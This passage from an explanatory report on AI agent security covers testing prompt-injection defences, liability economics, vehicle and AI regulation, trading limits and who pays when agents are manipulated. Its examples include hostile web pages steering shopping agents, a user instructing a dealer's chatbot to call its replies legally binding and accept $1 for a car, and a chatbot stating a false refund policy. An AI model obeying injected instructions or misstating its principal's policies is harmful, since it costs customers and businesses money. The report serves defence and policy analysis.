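The design cannot handle some requests. If Ana says, "Do whatever the plumber's email asks," the planner cannot write the program without reading the email, and letting it read the email would remove the protection. Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. If a program visits a public web page once for every unpaid bill, the page's owner can count Ana's unpaid bills without seeing them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully prevent such leaks.

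### What a fair test requires

A fair test states its threat model and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have made this assumption since the nineteenth century, because designs leak and a secret key is easier to replace than a whole system. For the Taboo Trap, testers would first attack the defence knowing the method but not the key, then repeat the test with the key to see how much the defence depends on keeping it secret.

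Testers also need to design attacks for the particular defence and have enough time and computing power to improve them. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no real computational security if someone can beat it with a day's use of rented computers. They recommend using human attackers as well as programs, and suggest that a defence's inventors try to break it themselves, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. Baek and colleagues found that adaptive testing was limited in the agent studies they reviewed, so many published success rates for defences are probably too high.

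Fixed tests are easy to run and can expose a bad defence, but passing them is only weak evidence that a defence is good. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. That estimate doesn't cover other kinds of attack, which an attacker will look for.

Tests of a defence should cover the whole system over a realistic period. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers, such as its model, its memory and its tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This follows largely from the assumption that the attack stays in its own layer, and many real attacks leave traces in several. The practical point is still sound, because a filter on today's emails will not find a false note that someone planted in the agent's memory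 last month. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions, so a high score on any of them is little evidence that a defence would stop such attacks.

Testers also have to measure how much a defence interferes with the system's normal work. An agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure, so they should report how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes and how often the defence raises a false alarm. Bunzel argues that they should also report results for a comparable system without the defence. Without that comparison, a buyer who knows that a protected classifier is 84% accurate cannot tell whether the defence reduced its accuracy by two percentage points or ten.

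People also need to check the test results. Many tests use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and an attack program that learns from its scores may find texts that the judging model wrongly counts as successes, though they don't harm the target. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Testers of a defence with a mathematical guarantee should concentrate on its assumptions. For smoothing, this means checking whether a real attacker would keep within the radius, and for CaMeL, whether the rules cover every tool and whether the software has bugs. For other defences, the most a test can show is that capable people tried hard to break them and failed. That result goes out of date whenever the owner changes the model or adds a tool, or someone publishes a better attack, so the owner has to repeat the test.

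## Who must secure these systems, and who pays when they are manipulated?

Repeating a security test whenever a model changes costs money, and the company that would pay for the test may lose little if an attack succeeds. Suppose a defence costs *C* and would prevent losses averaging *B*. Society gains from it if *B* is larger than *C*. But if the company would bear only a share *s* of the losses, the defence saves it money only if

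s · B > C

Suppose a car maker could spend €20 million on better checks of software updates and prevent €50 million in expected losses from crashes and thefts. If drivers, insurers and other road users would bear 90% of those losses, the checks would save the company only €5 million, leaving it €15 million worse off. A public scandal can raise the company's share of the losses, as the Jeep demonstration did for Fiat Chrysler.

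A bank's share of the losses when its AI assistant is manipulated depends largely on refund law. If a customer had typed their login details into the fake request in Bunq's app, the thief would have taken the customer's money. European banks must generally refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but they can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. In 2006, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared cash-machine fraud in the United States and Britain. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong, while British banks could leave the customer to prove the bank wrong. British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who expected to win disputes became careless. Other differences between the countries may have contributed.

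Website owners have the least reason to act. A forum could remove invisible text from its users' posts, but the benefit would go to the owners of visiting AI agents. These owners are strangers to the forum, and some are copying its pages without permission.

### Vehicles and drones

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to get official approval of a vehicle's cybersecurity before selling it. The EU has applied this rule to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. An authority first audits how the company finds and handles security risks, including those from its suppliers, and then checks how the company applied these processes to that model. After the sale, the company must keep watching for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes counterfeit satellite-navigation messages.

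Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, to prepare for approval. Engineers rate how much harm each attack could do and how feasible it is, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. A route from the entertainment system to the brakes, as in the Jeep, would score high on harm. The company then decides whether to remove, reduce or accept the risk. Neither document limits how often stickers may fool a car's sign recognition.

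The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. The regulator's security guidance is voluntary, but the regulator can demand a recall once a safety defect is discovered.

Drone makers often preload flight restrictions around airports and other sensitive sites. Rout and Kumar point out that authorities also announce temporary restrictions, for instance around large crowds, but have few ways to enforce them on a drone whose owner or attacker ignores them. Manufacturers can also withdraw protections they chose to add. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of its automatic flight blocks in the United States with warnings, leaving the pilot to decide whether to fly.

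### Connected products and AI in Europe

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act covers robot dogs and robot vacuum cleaners, along with the manufacturer's own cloud servers if the product needs them to work.

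The duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability. Sammy Azdoufal had no malicious purpose in reaching strangers' vacuum cleaners, so DJI would probably not have had to report that flaw even if the duty had existed at the time.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers many of the attacks on learning systems more directly. Developers of "high-risk" AI systems must make them suitably robust and secure, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

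| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles | Applies to all new vehicles in the EU |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Connected products | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, secure design and updates | Connected products | Starts 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Starts 2 December 2027 |
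| AI Act, Article 15 | AI in some regulated products, such as lifts | Starts 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Models such as those behind chatbots | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |

Even then, Article 15 won't cover most of the systems that attackers have manipulated so far. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include shopping, sorting email or answering questions about a bank account. Cars and drones have their own legislation, to which the Commission is supposed to add similar requirements. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the amending law also removed machinery, including many robots, from the Act's direct application. The Commission can instead add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation.

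The rules for general-purpose models could do more for AI agents, because the developer's training choices strongly affect how easily an injection succeeds. Developers of the most powerful models must test them against attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amending law expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit. However, these duties concern "systemic" risks, and invoices stolen a few at a time may never qualify.

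### What trading firms already have to do

Financial regulators have dealt with misbehaving trading programs for longer. Since the flash crash, US brokers have had to automatically block orders that exceed a client's credit limit or look like mistakes before they reach an exchange. Since 2018, EU trading firms have also had to test their programs, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

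Exchanges provide a second barrier. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Individual shares have shorter pauses. Finally, the law bans order spoofing. JPMorgan paid $920 million in 2020 to settle charges that its traders had spoofed the metals and US government bond markets.

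A mistake at Citigroup's London trading business in May 2022 shows how much the design of a limit matters. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it but let the other $189 billion through to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up warning without having to read all of it. UK regulators fined the firm about £62 million.

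Order limits suit AI agents because they cap spending no matter why an agent misbehaves. Regulators could enforce a duty to set such limits, but no one could meet a duty to prevent every deception.

But software can compare a share order's price and quantity with a limit, while a leaked address or a false promise has no price or quantity to compare. The market rules also assume that a professional firm runs the program. UK regulators can still assume this when a bank deploys its own agent. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) will use its existing rules on senior managers to hold bosses responsible. But a customer who runs an agent made by someone else can't inspect or retrain the model. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said, "Our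 frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

A limit that the bank or card network enforces on each agent would be a closer equivalent of the broker's check. The Mills Review, a report for the FCA, recommends letting consumers give agents what the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary calls "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority". The review also proposes giving each agent its own identity, so that a bank can tell who is acting and for whom.

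### When a chatbot makes a false promise

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy ruled out claims after travel. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

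Nobody had attacked the chatbot in that case, so it doesn't settle what happens when somebody does. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot's answer, and a customer who has manipulated a chatbot can hardly claim to have trusted it. In December 2023, Chris Bakke instructed a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything and call each reply legally binding. He then got it to accept $1 for a large Chevrolet, but the dealer did not hand over the car.

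The case is harder when an innocent customer relies on a promise that an outsider planted, perhaps in a review the chatbot read. Under the tribunal's reasoning, the outcome would depend on whether the company took reasonable care. A company that let its chatbot rely on strangers' reviews for information about refund policy would have a weak defence. If the company had restricted the chatbot to company documents and tested it against adaptive attacks, its defence would be stronger, and the customer might get nothing.

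Courts have also considered bad bargains between two programs. In 2017, after a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trader's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. Because the programs had followed their instructions, the court looked at what the trader's programmer knew, and found that the programmer had not known anyone would trade at those prices by mistake. Someone who writes a web page to deceive AI agents does know what mistake the agents will make, so a victim should find it easier to undo that bargain, provided the seller can be found.

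If a manipulated machine injures someone or destroys a consumer's property, the EU's new Product Liability Directive should help the victim get compensation. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes security a factor in whether a product is defective. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the victim just because an attacker exploited the defect. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a payment to a thief. The Commission had proposed a separate law on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

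### When an agent pays the wrong person

Suppose a hostile web page makes Ana's agent buy a €900 camera from an honest shop, which ships it to the attacker. Ana disputes the charge. Under the card networks' rules, her card issuer usually refunds her first and can then pass the loss to the shop through the shop's bank. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the shop can avoid the loss by proving that the cardholder authorised the payment. The evidence shops usually offer, such as the customer's device and browsing history, now describes the agent's servers. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, points out that large merchants can use contracts to shift such risks to the agent's provider, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power.

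Ana's protection is uncertain too. In the United States, consumer law caps a cardholder's liability for "unauthorized" use, which means use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. Ana gave her agent authority to shop. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet said how these definitions apply to AI agents. Chargeflow sells merchants software for contesting disputes, but its guide is unusually detailed about the card networks' rules.

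Visa's October 2026 rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, according to Chargeflow. The rulebook also requires the agent to buy only what fits the cardholder's criteria, but doesn't specify who pays when an attacker makes the agent buy something else. Disputes still go through the ordinary procedure. The law firm FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public processing rules.

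American Express plans to be more generous, promising on its page *The next generation of commerce* to cover US cardholders when a registered agent's purchase differs from what they approved. Cardholders must first try to return the goods, and a claim may fail if the instruction was too vague to check, such as a request for the "best" hotel. The promise might cover Ana's camera if her approved request had been for a train ticket. It would help much less with the fake documentation page that charged agents $3 for a licence key if the owner had approved whatever was needed to fix the error.

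Several US banks have moved in the opposite direction. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), customers are "solely responsible" for instructions from a third party's AI agent, even if those instructions conflict with what the customer told the agent. The bank does not have to investigate. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported similar warnings in November. Courts may not enforce all of these terms, because customers cannot waive their rights under the US law on electronic transfers. However, that law excludes many wire transfers.

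Banks also have a commercial reason to discourage outside agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents could move that money to interest-paying accounts and the banks had to pay 3% to keep it, the cost would be about $47 billion a year. The banks' security concerns can still be genuine, but restrictions that protect this much profit deserve scrutiny.

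None of these arrangements puts much of the loss on the agent's developer, who can do the most to stop the agent from following a stranger's instructions. Chargeflow found no card-network rule that makes the developer pay for a disputed purchase, although Visa can expel a provider from its programme. A better rule might divide the loss according to who had control, so that the developer pays when the agent exceeds a recorded limit and the customer pays when the purchase was within it. This would require a reliable record of what the customer asked for. Six banks have requested such a record, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

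### Do security duties reduce incidents?

The best evidence comes from older technology. In October 2015, US card networks began holding whichever side had not adopted chip cards, the shop or the bank, liable for counterfeit-card fraud in shops. Visa reported that such fraud had fallen 76% by December 2018 at shops that had upgraded. These shops may already have been more careful than others, and many criminals moved to online fraud. Still, chips are hard to copy, and the new liability gave shops a reason to install chip readers.

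Requirements to report incidents seem to have a smaller effect. In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared US states before and after the states required companies to tell people about data breaches, and found that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. Reports can also help in ways this figure doesn't measure, such as by warning other companies that use the same software.

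It is too early to tell for vehicles and AI. Regulation 155 has covered all new cars in the EU for just over two years, and malicious takeovers of moving cars were already so rare that a fall would be hard to detect. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty is three months old and will probably raise the number of recorded incidents at first, because companies must now disclose them.

Trading halts have a mixed record. Market-wide halts stopped US trading four times in March 2020, and prices did not collapse as suddenly as in the flash crash. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. A manipulator who profits from a pause might also try to cause one.

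### Paperwork, small firms and researchers

A company can satisfy an auditor without being secure. The US retailer Target passed an assessment against the card industry's security standard in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen some 40 million card numbers from it. This objection applies especially to audits of processes, like the one under Regulation 155, because they check how a company makes decisions more than how its products withstand attack. Regulators could add adaptive tests by outsiders, but these cost more and go out of date.

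Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. A €500,000 security programme adds €0.50 to the cost of each robot if a company makes a million, but €500 if it makes a thousand. The Cyber Resilience Act gives small firms limited relief by exempting them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Large firms may also drop older products. Porsche, for example, stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because its electronics did not meet the new cybersecurity rules. Buyers lost a choice, but the EU avoided several more years of new cars with an outdated design.

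Fast reporting also carries a risk. Before the Act passed, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that telling government agencies about flaws before a fix exists would create a collection of unfixed flaws that spies and criminals would want to steal. The final law lets authorities delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

People who find these flaws can also face legal trouble. In 2013, Volkswagen obtained an English court order that stopped Flavio Garcia and colleagues from publishing weaknesses in a widely used car immobiliser. Their paper appeared two years later with one sentence removed. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024, US copyright officials refused to create an exemption for researchers who bypass an AI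 system's restrictions to study its flaws, partly because they thought other laws and companies' terms of use were the main obstacle. A legal right to test, with conditions such as limiting harm and informing the manufacturer first, would cost governments very little and give companies fewer ways to keep a known flaw quiet.
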